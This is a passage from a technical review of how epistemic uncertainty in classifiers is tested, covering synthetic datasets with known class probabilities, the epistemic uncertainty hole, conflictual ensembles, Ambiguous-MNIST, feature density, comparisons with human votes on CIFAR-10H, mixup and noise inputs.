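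Joint scores are less informative for inputs with many dimensions, because a few randomly chosen inputs are seldom similar enough for one label to help predict another. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) therefore builds its test around random pairs of inputs instead of inputs scattered across the training distribution. The model must also be able to make a joint prediction that differs from the product of its separate predictions. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that this assumes a hierarchical structure, such as an ensemble or a distribution over weights, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

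A joint score still depends on which inputs the researchers choose. Two ensembles with identical joint predictions on every combination of test inputs can make different predictions in a gap, as the fish classifiers did. Researchers could calculate joint scores on gap splits but not on noise, because the scores require labels and noise has none.

### Modelling the inputs as well

*Position* (2026) uses "joint" in another sense, to mean the probability of an input and its label together. This is the class probability multiplied by the input density, which measures how common such inputs are. The paper argues that a classifier that ignores the density makes an unstated assumption about the inputs. In one experiment, it ranked a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs by several measures of uncertainty, to see which best identified the inputs a classifier should decline. Epistemic uncertainty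 gave the weakest ranking.

A model of the input density can flag noise directly, but its score on held-out images does not check this well either. Suppose we take a model that has learned the density of real images perfectly and move 1% of its probability to images of static. The log-likelihood of each held-out image falls by only about 0.01, even though one in every hundred images sampled from the model would now be static.

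## Controlled experiments with synthetic data and training sets of different sizes

Researchers can avoid some of these limits by generating data from a formula that gives the true class probabilities for every possible input. They can then check the classifier's prediction for any input, including those that would almost never appear in a test set. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) calls known class probabilities essential for synthetic calibration tests.

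### Two clusters on a plane

In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) drew 200 points per class from two clusters, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and mapped the predictive entropy of different models over the plane. A Gaussian process was uncertain everywhere except near the clusters. Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks were uncertain only near the decision boundary, and confident about many points far from both clusters. Enlarging the dropout network to as many as 10,000 units or four hidden layers did not change this.

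They trained one of the Bayesian networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that usually approximates the exact Bayesian answer much better than dropout does. A poor approximation is therefore unlikely to explain why this network was confident far from the data, which is consistent with D'Angelo and Henning's argument that the prior is responsible.

Both clusters come from normal distributions with the same spread, so the true class probabilities approach 0 and 1 as inputs move away from the boundary. The networks' map was therefore closer to the true probabilities than the Gaussian process's map. The Gaussian process looks better only if a model should be uncertain wherever it has no examples.

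### Two classes around a common centre

Grefsrud and colleagues compared predictions directly with the true probabilities. Each input is a point on a plane, and its class depends only on its distance $r$ from the centre. The two classes are equally common and spread evenly in all directions. The average distance from the centre is 10 for class 1 and 18 for class 2 in dataset A, and 6 for class 1 and 12 for class 2 in dataset B.

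The distances follow gamma distributions, which are humps with a long right tail set by two numbers, a shape and a scale. The pairs for classes 1 and 2 are (5, 2) and (3, 6) in dataset A, and (3, 2) and (3, 4) in dataset B. The paper says that the shape comes first, but this appears to be a slip. That order would make the best possible accuracy 70.8% on dataset A and 72.0% on dataset B, whereas the paper reports 73.8% and 73.9%. Putting the scale first gives 74.0% and 73.5%, a difference that chance can explain in a validation set of 5,000 points. In dataset B, the true probability of class 1 is then

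$$P(\text{class 1} \mid r) = \frac{54}{54 + r^2}$$

and the corresponding calculation for dataset A gives a less regular pattern:

| Distance $r$ | Class 1, dataset A | Class 1, dataset B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 50 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.005 |

In dataset B, class 2 becomes steadily more likely with distance, but in dataset A the trend reverses at a distance of 30, where few training points remain.

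The study tested six methods. Four use neural networks with ReLU units: an ordinary ensemble of 20 networks, an ensemble trained with "conflictual loss" (explained below), Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The other two are a Gaussian process with a radial basis function kernel and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates how common inputs of each class are at each location and derives the class probabilities from that. The study trained each method on sets of 250 to 10,000 points. It measured epistemic uncertainty as the standard deviation of the class probability, which is 0.29 under a flat prior with no data.

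Besides an ordinary test set of 10,000 points, Grefsrud and colleagues made two sets of 130 distant points, one at distances of 80 to 120 and the other at 700 to 1,000. Each set has points at 26 distances in each of five directions.

Near the data, all six methods were fairly well calibrated, and they improved with more training points. Far away they differed sharply:

| Method | Probabilities at distant points | Epistemic uncertainty there |
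| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ensemble, conflictual ensemble, dropout | Almost entirely on one class | About 0, with one exception |
| Evidential deep learning | Noisy, around 0.9, in dataset A; extreme in dataset B | Mostly about 0 |
| Gaussian process | About 0.5 | High, but lower with more training data |
| Mixture model | About 0.5 with little data, drifting towards 1 with more | High |

The exception was the ordinary ensemble trained on 5,000 points from dataset A, whose members happened to diverge. Grefsrud and colleagues also varied the networks' size, learning rate and other settings. Some settings gave less extreme probabilities at distant points, but those networks had learned the task badly. The theorem of Hein and colleagues predicts these extreme probabilities for ReLU networks.

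The two cautious methods also had problems. Extra training data lowered the Gaussian process's uncertainty at distant points, although none of the new examples fell near them. A single fitted constant sets the variance of the Gaussian process's scores everywhere, and in dataset A this constant fell from 1.97 with 250 points to 1.09 with 10,000. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect that numerical errors caused the mixture model's drift towards 1, because the densities it divides are extremely small that far from the data.

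They then replaced ReLU with tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1. Far from the data, probabilities levelled off around 0.8 instead of reaching 1, and uncertainty stayed above zero. In dataset B, uncertainty rose with distance for both kinds of ensemble once they had at least 1,000 training points. In dataset A, it did not clearly rise for either ensemble or for dropout. It did rise for evidential deep learning, but those estimates varied wildly with direction. Tanh therefore prevented the most extreme predictions but did not reliably raise uncertainty for distant points.

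### When the confident networks were right

Grefsrud and colleagues define the tail of dataset B as distances above 20, which contains about 5% of the data. The networks' confident predictions there matched the true probabilities almost perfectly. The Gaussian process and the mixture model gave probabilities closer to 0.5 and had worse calibration scores.

At a distance of 30, for example, the true probability of class 2 is 0.94. A cautious prediction of 0.7 has an average log loss of 0.40. A prediction of 0.99 is too confident, but its average loss is only 0.27. At the distant points, the ideal prediction is also close to certainty, because the true probability of class 2 is 0.992 at a distance of 80 and 0.9999 at 700.

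The networks did worse in dataset A, where they first underestimated the probability of class 1 in the tail and then overestimated it. They continued a trend in both datasets, but this was accurate only in the other one.

The cautious models were too uncertain in the tail, but their caution is easier to defend at the distant points. A training set of 5,000 points contains more than 250 at distances above 20, most of them from class 2, so a model that stays near 0.5 there makes poor use of the evidence. But even a training set of 10,000 would almost never contain a point beyond 60. If we changed the formula so that class 1 dominated beyond that distance, the training data and ordinary test scores would almost certainly stay the same, but the confident networks would be badly wrong at every distant point.

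So the score at distant points depends on how the designers chose to continue the formula. Giving class 2 a probability of 0.99 there leads to a lower expected log loss than predicting 0.5 only if the chance that class 2 still dominates is above 85%. Someone might have good reason to believe that, as with the electronic component at 500°C, but the reason would have to come from outside the training data. A fairer test would average the scores over many formulas that agree near the data and differ elsewhere. Cautious predictions would then score well or badly depending on how often trends continue in that collection.

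Grefsrud and colleagues also tested a case where both classes come from the same distribution, so the true probability is 0.5 everywhere and no confident prediction can be right. At distant points, the probabilities from the ordinary ensemble, the conflictual ensemble and dropout varied greatly with direction and training settings. The data contained no real trend for the networks to continue, so these variations must come from chance patterns in the data and from training.

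Evidential deep learning could return 0.5 at distant points, but with an uncertainty near zero, as if it had strong evidence for a coin flip. The Gaussian process also stayed near 0.5, but its fitted constant shrank towards zero as data accumulated, and its uncertainty disappeared everywhere. Only the mixture model gave both a probability of about 0.5 and an uncertainty of about 0.29 far from the data. (Training difficulties limited the test of the Gaussian process and the mixture model to 2,000 points.)

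### More data should mean less epistemic uncertainty

Another kind of controlled experiment varies the amount of training data and checks only whether uncertainty moves in the right direction. It does not require the true probabilities, so it also works with real images. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024) proposes that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, and that it should rise as the model gets larger, because a more flexible model can fit the same data in more ways.

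Both hold exactly in a simple case. For Bayesian linear regression with $K$ uncorrelated features and $N$ examples, the average epistemic variance is

$$\frac{K}{1/\sigma_0^2 + N/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of each weight and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. If both variances are 1, ten features and 99 examples give 0.1. Doubling the features doubles this, and roughly doubling the examples halves it.

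For classifiers, Fellaji and colleagues prove that new examples cannot raise the mutual-information measure on average, although one surprising example can. The proof assumes exact Bayesian inference and labels that are independent given the model's parameters. Young shows that without this independence, ordinary training examples can raise epistemic uncertainty even on average. In Young's example, the unknown is which of two Gaussian processes produced the data, and labels at different inputs remain correlated even when the process is known.

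How fast uncertainty should fall also depends on where the new examples come from. Suppose that in Young's construction with inputs A and B, each training example has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from B. After 1,000 examples, there is a 90% chance that B has not appeared, so the average remaining uncertainty about its label is 0.90 bits. After 10,000 examples, it is 0.37 bits. A gap with few training examples could therefore stay almost as uncertain as an empty one for a long time.

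### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Practical methods often violate even the first principle. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10. With more than about a thousand images, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew. Below that size, it rose as images were added, so the ensembles with the least training data had the lowest epistemic uncertainty.

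Fellaji and Pennerath then varied model size and training set size together, using simple networks with two hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty dropped for large models with little data, where it should have peaked. This happened with both ensembles and dropout, and they call it the epistemic uncertainty hole. The large models were at least as accurate as the small ones, so accuracy did not reveal the problem. In the hole, the AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers fell below 0.5, which is worse than random scores. An earlier study, *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (2021), also found most methods miscalibrated with small training sets.

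Fellaji and colleagues counted how often each method obeyed the two principles. The table shows the share of steps to a larger training set, or to a smaller model, that lowered the average epistemic uncertainty. The three figures are for MNIST, SVHN (the house numbers) and CIFAR-10:

| Method | Larger training set | Smaller model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100%, 92%, 77% | 0%, 0%, 12% |
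| Ordinary ensemble | 100%, 88%, 42% | 0%, 17%, 15% |
| Evidential deep learning | 92%, 88%, 92% | 6%, 15%, 6% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 100%, 97%, 98% | 96%, 98%, 100% |

Fellaji and colleagues argue that exact Bayesian calculation would satisfy the first principle on average, so violations point to a poor approximation. The second principle has weaker support because their proof compares a large model with an average over many smaller ones, not with one particular smaller model.

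Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests why larger models disagree less. If several ensembles each average 64 members, the variance between their averages is 1/64 of the variance between individual members, even though the members are as diverse as before. Kirsch proposes that a wide network does something similar internally, because it averages over many units. In experiments on MNIST, disagreement shrank as networks got wider, while accuracy stayed stable and the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing improved slightly. Uncertainty can therefore shrink overall without becoming worse at ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones. Kirsch notes that other explanations remain possible.

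### Conflictual loss

The conflictual ensemble obeyed both principles almost perfectly because its training makes the members disagree. Each member favours one class. For every 20 real examples, its training objective in effect includes one fake example of that class:

$$L_c = -\sum_{(x,y)} \left[\log p(y \mid x) + 0.05\, \log p(c \mid x)\right]$$

Here $c$ is the favoured class. With very little data, the fake examples are enough to pull the members apart, which fills the hole.

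The number of fake examples grows with the number of real ones, so the disagreement between members never disappears. In a two-class problem, if an input always belongs to class 1, the member favouring class 1 should give class 1 a probability of 1, while the member favouring class 2 should give it only 1/1.05, or about 0.95, however many examples it is trained on. The influence of a Beta prior, by contrast, fades as data accumulate.

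The two principles cover only whether uncertainty should rise or fall, so they cannot show whether its amount is right. Average epistemic uncertainty on MNIST was 0.245 for the conflictual ensemble and 0.014 for the ordinary one, and the principles cannot determine which is closer to the truth. A decline in measured uncertainty can also be misleading, as in Young's proof about vanishing disagreement, which an experiment confirmed with a drop of three orders of magnitude.

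The fake examples also sit only at training inputs, so they have no direct effect elsewhere. Grefsrud and colleagues used one fake example for every ten real ones. Their conflictual ensembles of ReLU networks behaved well on a test set as the training data grew, but were as certain as ordinary ensembles at points far from the training data.

### Correlating uncertainty with sparsity

A more direct test checks whether epistemic uncertainty is high where training data are sparse. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, uses the Epistemic Uncertainty Coefficient, which Simonides proposed. The coefficient is the correlation between a model's epistemic uncertainty and the negative logarithm of the training data's estimated density. To estimate the density, the method places a small bell curve on every training input and adds the curves up.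 A coefficient of 1 means that uncertainty increases exactly linearly with the negative log density.

Klein applied it to Bayesian networks that had to predict a noisy wave from data with deliberate gaps, and compared it with the AUROC for separating inputs in the gaps from inputs in regions with data. The networks differed only in their activation function:

| Activation function | Correlation with sparsity | AUROC |
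| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanhshrink | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Sine | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| GELU | 0.04 | 0.99 |

The Tanhshrink network had the highest correlation of the networks tested, but it clearly underestimated its uncertainty in the gaps. Correlation ignores scale, so it would stay the same if every uncertainty were divided by 100.

The coefficient can also be low for a sensible model. With a single training example and inputs at distances of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 times the width of the bell curve, the negative log density rises with the square of the distance, by 0, 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8. With a length scale equal to that width, the earlier formula for a Gaussian process gives variances of 0, 0.63, 0.98, 1.00 and 1.00. The variance rises quickly and then levels off at its maximum, as it should, but its correlation with the negative log density is only 0.69. A model whose variance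 was a millionth of the squared distance would score 1, even though it would be almost certain at all five inputs.

Klein recommends AUROC as a complement because users mostly need to know whether uncertainty can identify inputs outside the training data. AUROC also ignores scale, so neither measure can show that the uncertainty is large enough. Using either one also assumes that sparse data should always mean high uncertainty, which is disputed for trends that continue beyond the data.

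### From two dimensions to images and text

Results do not carry over well even between simple problems. Klein's network with sigmoid units had an AUROC of 0.98 on the wave, but only 0.48 on a classification problem with two interlocking crescents of points. That is no better than random scores, while a network with sine units had 0.97 on the crescents. Klein's networks also tended to assign epistemic uncertainty to the overlap between the crescents, where aleatoric uncertainty should have dominated.

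In the two-dimensional dataset B, points near the centre are familiar and those at a distance of 100 are not. With many dimensions, distance from the centre can be a very poor guide to familiarity. A small colour image, for example, has 3,072 values. If each followed an independent normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, nearly every point would lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre, and the centre itself would be far from all of them. Real images are not distributed like this, so the calculation only illustrates the problem.

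Density also becomes much harder to estimate, because almost all of such a space contains no examples. Measures such as Klein's correlation would then depend on features from another network and inherit its biases.

Images have no close equivalent to the distant points used by Grefsrud and colleagues, because pixel values have fixed limits. Text is made of discrete words, so it cannot be scaled up at all. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising from their three datasets and suggest that the methods might work better on bounded or discrete data. Toy problems also leave out the learned features that image classifiers rely on. In another of Klein's experiments, a small convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in an image, separated clothing from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.93. A simple network trained with the same Bayesian method reached 0.75.

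*ProbabilityBench* (2026) extends the use of known formulas to text. It generates short documents about peer review, covert transfers and credit risk, each with exact class probabilities, so researchers can check a language model's stated probabilities without collecting many labels. The documents come from fixed templates, so they vary far less than documents people write.

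## Tests with images that lie between classes

There is no formula for the true class probabilities of real images, so the controlled tests in the previous section have no exact equivalent. Researchers instead make images that lie partway between two classes, or collect photographs that people find hard to classify. With both kinds of image, the hardest part is deciding what a good classifier should output.

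### Ways to get an in-between image

The simplest way to make an image between two classes is to average the pixels of an image from each. The average of a 3 and a 7 looks like a double exposure, with both digits visible in grey. Real handwriting rarely looks like this. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found that about 82% of the pixels in MNIST are close to black and 8% are close to white. In an average of two digits, the pixels are mid-grey wherever only one digit has a stroke.

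A generative model can produce more natural in-between images. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. Decoding the average of the codes for a 4 and a 9 can produce a single, sharp digit with an almost closed top, which someone might write by hand. With less similar digits, the result may be a smudge.

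Rotating a digit, by contrast, mostly tests whether confidence falls as a familiar shape becomes unfamiliar. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, but halfway through the turn it lies on its side and looks like neither. A 4 never turns into another digit, so its correct label is the same at every angle.

Researchers can also ask many people to label each unaltered image. People often disagree about small, blurred photographs. Because these photographs come from the same source as the training data, they are useful for testing overlap regions but much less useful for testing gaps.

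### Ambiguous or unfamiliar

For a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, epistemic uncertainty should be low if the training data contain many similar digits with mixed labels (an overlap region) and high if they contain only neat digits (a gap region). A tester therefore needs to know what the classifier was trained on to judge whether its uncertainty is right.

A double exposure of a 3 and a 7 is unfamiliar to almost any digit classifier. The class probabilities for it are also hard to interpret, because the image plainly shows both digits, whereas probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 would mean that it shows only one and that the two are equally likely.

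Google PAIR has an interactive digit classifier that lets readers redraw an 8 as a 0, or a 7 as a 9, and watch the probabilities change. Google PAIR asks readers whether they agree with the predictions along the way but gives no correct answers for comparison.

It also explains that a single model often switches abruptly from one class to another, and that averaging several models makes the change more gradual. For example, suppose five classifiers switch from 7 to 9 at 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60% of the way through a transition. At 52%, three give 9 a probability of 1 and two give it a probability of 0, so the average is 0.6. That uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between the classifiers, which is appropriate if the halfway digit is unfamiliar but not if it is familiar and ambiguous.

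### Ambiguous-MNIST

Mukhoti and colleagues wanted images that people would recognise as digits without being sure which ones. They trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST that encodes each image as 32 numbers. Then they took two to four images, each of a different digit, mixed their codes in random proportions and decoded the result.

To remove the smudges, they trained an ensemble of five small networks on ordinary MNIST and split its uncertainty with the entropy formulas from the first section. They kept an image only if its total uncertainty was at least 0.07 bits and the epistemic part was at most 0.07 bits. Suppose the five networks give an image probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 of being a 4, and put the remaining probability on 9. The epistemic part is 0.06 bits, so they would keep the image. If the probabilities were 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8, the epistemic part would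 be 0.14 bits and they would discard it.

About four million images passed, but most were barely ambiguous. Half had a total entropy below about 0.18 bits, which is the entropy of a two-class prediction that gives one class a probability of 0.97. The final selection, called Ambiguous-MNIST, therefore favours the more ambiguous images. It has 6,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing, each with ten labels sampled from the ensemble's average prediction. An image with probabilities of 0.6 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 9 would get about six labels of 4 and four of 9. Dirty-MNIST combines Ambiguous-MNIST with ordinary MNIST in equal parts.

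The most ambiguous images were so rare that the selection repeats them. According to the counts in Mukhoti and colleagues' published code, only 26 images in the pool had an entropy above 2 bits, but the test half has about 150 entries in that range. Some of these images almost certainly also appear in the training half.

The procedure is also circular, because the same ensemble chose the images and labelled them. Agreement among its members does not prove that an image is familiar, and the procedure does not check whether people find the images ambiguous.

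The labels are still valid for training new networks. They are random, with known probabilities, so the classes truly overlap at the ambiguous digits for a network trained on Dirty-MNIST. Mukhoti and colleagues discarded the original ensemble and tested new networks.

Other studies have used labels from people instead. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated digits on the decision boundaries of neural networks, and 246 people labelled 19,943 of them. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) used the same approach for facial expressions, with 1,678 images and 66 people. Human labels remove only half of the circularity, because a model still chose the images. Since the method selects images that make a network uncertain, it is poorly suited to finding images that are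 ambiguous to people but that networks classify confidently.

### Separate scores for ambiguity and unfamiliarity

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) tested whether softmax entropy can distinguish ambiguous digits from unfamiliar images. Three networks trained on Dirty-MNIST classified its test digits and images from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Entropy separated the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. But entropy for clothing ranged from low to high and overlapped heavily with that for ambiguous digits.

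Mukhoti and colleagues also proved that if an ensemble ranks such images correctly, at least one of its members must rank them in the wrong order. Suppose an ensemble gives a shoe and an ambiguous digit the same total entropy, but the epistemic part is larger for the shoe. The aleatoric part, which is the average of the members' own entropies, must then be smaller for the shoe. So at least one member has a lower entropy for the shoe than for the digit.

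The split ensemble in the first section is an extreme case because each member's prediction was nearly certain. Any member used alone would make an unfamiliar input look far more certain than an ambiguous digit with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5.

The remedy, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), calculates two scores from a single network. The network uses residual blocks and spectral normalisation, as SNGP does, so that unfamiliar images do not get the same features as familiar ones. After training, DDU fits a multidimensional bell curve to the features of each class and adds the curves up:

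$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\, q(z \mid y)$$

Here $z$ is the image's list of features, $q(y)$ is the share of training examples in class $y$, and $q(z \mid y)$ is the height of that class's bell curve at $z$. The total is called the feature density. A low density indicates high epistemic uncertainty, and users should then disregard the class probabilities. If the density is high, softmax entropy measures the aleatoric uncertainty.

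The table gives the AUROC for separating clothing from the digits in Dirty-MNIST, and the expected calibration error on the digits:

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet | 0.84 | 0.71 | 2.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 2.1% |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.83 | 0.999 | 2.3% |

Feature density worked almost perfectly with the ResNet but was worse than entropy with LeNet, an older and much smaller network. Neither LeNet nor VGG-16 has residual blocks or spectral normalisation, but the three networks differ in other ways too, so this comparison cannot show which difference mattered. Their calibration errors are nearly the same, despite the difference in how well feature density worked.

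Feature density cannot replace entropy, because it does not separate ambiguous digits from clear ones. Distance scores can also confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. DUQ, for example, measures how close an image's features are to a central point for each class. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous digit lies between two of these points, so it can seem far from both, as an unfamiliar image does.

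This confusion causes problems when researchers use uncertainty to choose which images to label. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain images from a pool. With ordinary MNIST as the pool, a network needed 245 labels to reach 90% accuracy when they chose images by softmax entropy, and 160 when they chose by feature density. They then used a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. Accuracy peaked at 50% with softmax entropy, but reached 70% at 240 labels with feature density. For an ensemble, choosing by mutual information also worked better than choosing by total entropy.

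Carefully selected benchmarks tend to hide the problem. If hardly any familiar images are ambiguous, high entropy usually means that an image is unfamiliar, so entropy looks like a good way to detect unfamiliar images.

### Comparing classifiers with human votes

In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues asked 2,571 people to classify all 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so some are hard to recognise. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers, about 51 per photograph. Classifiers of the time reproduced the spread of human answers only when trained on it.

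*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) reports a similar comparison with eight pretrained networks fine-tuned on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels. The rank correlation between the entropy of a network's predictions and human disagreement was only 0.24 to 0.35. For 50.4% of the photographs, all eight networks predicted the same class but people disagreed with one another.

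The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because a single dissenting answer out of about 51 counts as disagreement. Suppose every photograph were clear and people clicked on the wrong answer 2% of the time. All 51 people would then agree on only 36% of the photographs, the share that Singh and Pakrashi found. Eight voters with the same error rate would agree on 85%, close to the networks' 83.5%. Some of the photographs really are ambiguous, but counting unanimous votes cannot show how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity and how much from wrong clicks. The networks can also be unanimous without being confident, since all eight would choose "cat" even if each gave it a probability of only 0.6 and gave "dog" 0.4.

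The correlation is better evidence because it uses the probabilities, although slips lower it too. Comparing one half of the human answers with the other half would show how high the correlation could be for a perfect classifier.

People did tend to disagree more about the photographs on which the networks were less confident. The networks' average confidence was above 0.95 for 84% of the photographs. Human disagreement on these, measured by entropy as a fraction of its maximum, averaged 0.057. The average for all photographs was 0.075, so it must have been about 0.17 for the remaining 16%, three times as high.

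Singh and Pakrashi also used FER+, a set of face images in which up to ten people labeled each face with one of eight emotions. The correlations were higher, at 0.41 to 0.55. One possible reason, which they note, is that the training labels for FER+ came from majority votes, unlike those for CIFAR-10. Another is that people disagreed much more about faces, so careless mistakes had less influence on the ranking. On 33.5% of the faces, the networks all agreed while the people disagreed. This comparison is fairer than the one for CIFAR-10H because the numbers of networks and people are similar.

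Whether a classifier should match human votes depends on its purpose. On the 5,044 photographs where only the people disagreed, the networks' majority choice was wrong for only eight. A classifier meant to predict the correct label should be almost certain about these photographs, but one meant to predict how the next person will answer should be less certain. On the 1,195 face images where only the people disagreed, the networks' majority choice was wrong for 103, or 9%, so a classifier with either purpose should not be almost certain about them.

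### Whether a 50/50 mixture looks 50/50

Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, averaged the pixels of paired CIFAR-10 photographs in eleven proportions and asked 70 people to pick the mixture that others would most likely see as half and half. The choices were close to the true midpoint on average. But for 101 of the 249 pairs, the chosen midpoint was off by 15 percentage points or more in at least one version of the task.

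Another 81 people looked at single mixtures, knowing which two classes each contained, and estimated the proportions. Their median estimate was about right for equal mixtures, but estimates varied widely between images. People judged one equal mixture of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. Their average confidence was lowest for equal mixtures, at 0.63, compared with 0.79 when one image made up 90% of the mixture.

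So the mixing proportion is a reasonable guide to what people see on average, but a poor label for individual images. These participants were also estimating proportions, not the chance that an image shows a bird. In a small follow-up, eight people could assign probabilities to all ten classes, and they sometimes included classes that were not in the mixture.

In *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026) used more natural mixtures. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, turns a text prompt into a list of numbers that guides the picture. Hu and colleagues mixed the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in five proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit, and generated 300 pictures. Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and had to choose duck or rabbit. Eight classifiers trained on ImageNet, ranging from AlexNet (2012)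 to a vision transformer, classified the same pictures.

People switched from duck to rabbit when the mixture was 47% to 49% rabbit, depending on how strictly the generator followed the prompt. The classifiers switched earlier, at 36% to 46%, and most switched more abruptly. A second experiment with elephants and rabbits gave similar results, although the classifiers' shifts were smaller.

This experiment locates the boundary, but it does not show how uncertain the classifiers were. Hu and colleagues used only the probabilities for duck and rabbit and rescaled them to add up to one, so a classifier that gave 0.02 to rabbit, 0.01 to duck and the rest to other classes would count as 67% rabbit. The results are also averages over many pictures, so a classifier that was certain of a rabbit in half of them and a duck in the other half would have the same average as one that gave each animal 0.5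 every time.

### Training on mixed images

Pixel averages are also training data for a popular method called mixup. It repeatedly takes two training images and a random proportion $\lambda$, and mixes both the images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

Each label is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If an image is 70% cat photo and 30% truck photo, and the labels are mixed in the same proportions, the target is 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck. Training on such targets directly teaches a network to change its probabilities steadily as the mix shifts from one image to the other.

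If researchers then test the network on pixel averages and find 0.5 and 0.5 at the midpoint, they have only confirmed that it learned its training task. The mixtures are now familiar, so this is an in-distribution test, and the result may not carry over to rotated digits or to images from a generative model. Testing on images made in a different way, or on naturally ambiguous ones, would be more informative. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) follows this principle by training all its models on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and using the human votes in CIFAR-10H only for testing.

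Collins and colleagues ran a test of this kind for mixup. They trained networks on 7,000 ordinary photographs, with or without 2,070 mixtures, and compared the predictions with human votes on 3,000 unmixed photographs. The table gives the cross-entropy, which is the average log loss against the spread of human answers:

| Labels for the added mixtures | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- |
| No mixtures added | 2.02 |
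| Equal probabilities for all classes | 2.16 |
| Mixup proportions | 1.65 |
| Proportions estimated by people | 1.78 |
| People's estimates, softened where they were unsure | 1.48 |

Mixup therefore improved predictions on unmixed photographs. Human estimates helped more only when the labels also reflected people's confidence. In a larger experiment that mixed images throughout training, adjusting the proportions to fit human judgments made almost no difference (1.16 versus 1.15 for ordinary mixup).

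Peterson and colleagues objected that mixup treats all pairs of classes alike. An equal blend of a cat and a dog gets the same 50/50 label split as an equal blend of a cat and a truck, although cats and dogs are much easier to confuse. Mixing can also produce wrong labels. If a component fails at 10°C and at 30°C but works at 20°C, mixing the two failures equally produces an example at 20°C labelled "fails".

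Mixup can also make a gap region look like an overlap region. In the fish example, an equal mixture of a 20 cm male and a 50 cm female is a 35 cm fish labelled half male and half female. Invented examples like this fill the gap, so the members of an ensemble are likely to learn similar probabilities there. Total entropy is then high around the middle of the gap, as it should be, but because the members agree, the measured epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, even though nobody has measured a fish of that length. If the clusters on both sides of a gap belong to the same class, every mixture of them gets that class as its label, and mixup trains the network to be confident throughout the gap.

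## Tests with random noise

A classifier's output is easier to judge on noise than on an in-between image, where the right output depends on what the classifier has learned from and on what people see in the picture. Researchers disagree about whether noise should get equal probabilities or a "none of these" output, but hardly anyone defends a confident prediction. Noise is also very easy to generate and needs no labels.

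### How to make noise

The simplest methods choose every colour value of every pixel independently. Uniform noise draws each value evenly between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise draws it from a bell curve around 0.5. A harsher version sets each value to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Researchers can also shuffle the pixels of a real image, which destroys the picture but keeps its colours. For example, a shuffled handwritten digit is still mostly black, whereas uniform noise has an average brightness of 0.5.

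None of these recipes gives neighbouring pixels similar colours, as photographs do. Two independent uniform values between 0 and 1 differ by 0.33 on average, much more than neighbouring pixels in most photographs. A program that measured only this difference could detect uniform noise almost perfectly, even if it couldn't tell a cat from a truck. Low confidence on uniform noise is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will have low confidence on other images that contain nothing to classify.

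Smoothed noise is harder to detect this way. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which turns the speckle into soft blotches. It also lowers the contrast, since a plain average of 25 independent values varies only a fifth as much as a single value. Researchers therefore often stretch the result back to the full range from 0 to 1.

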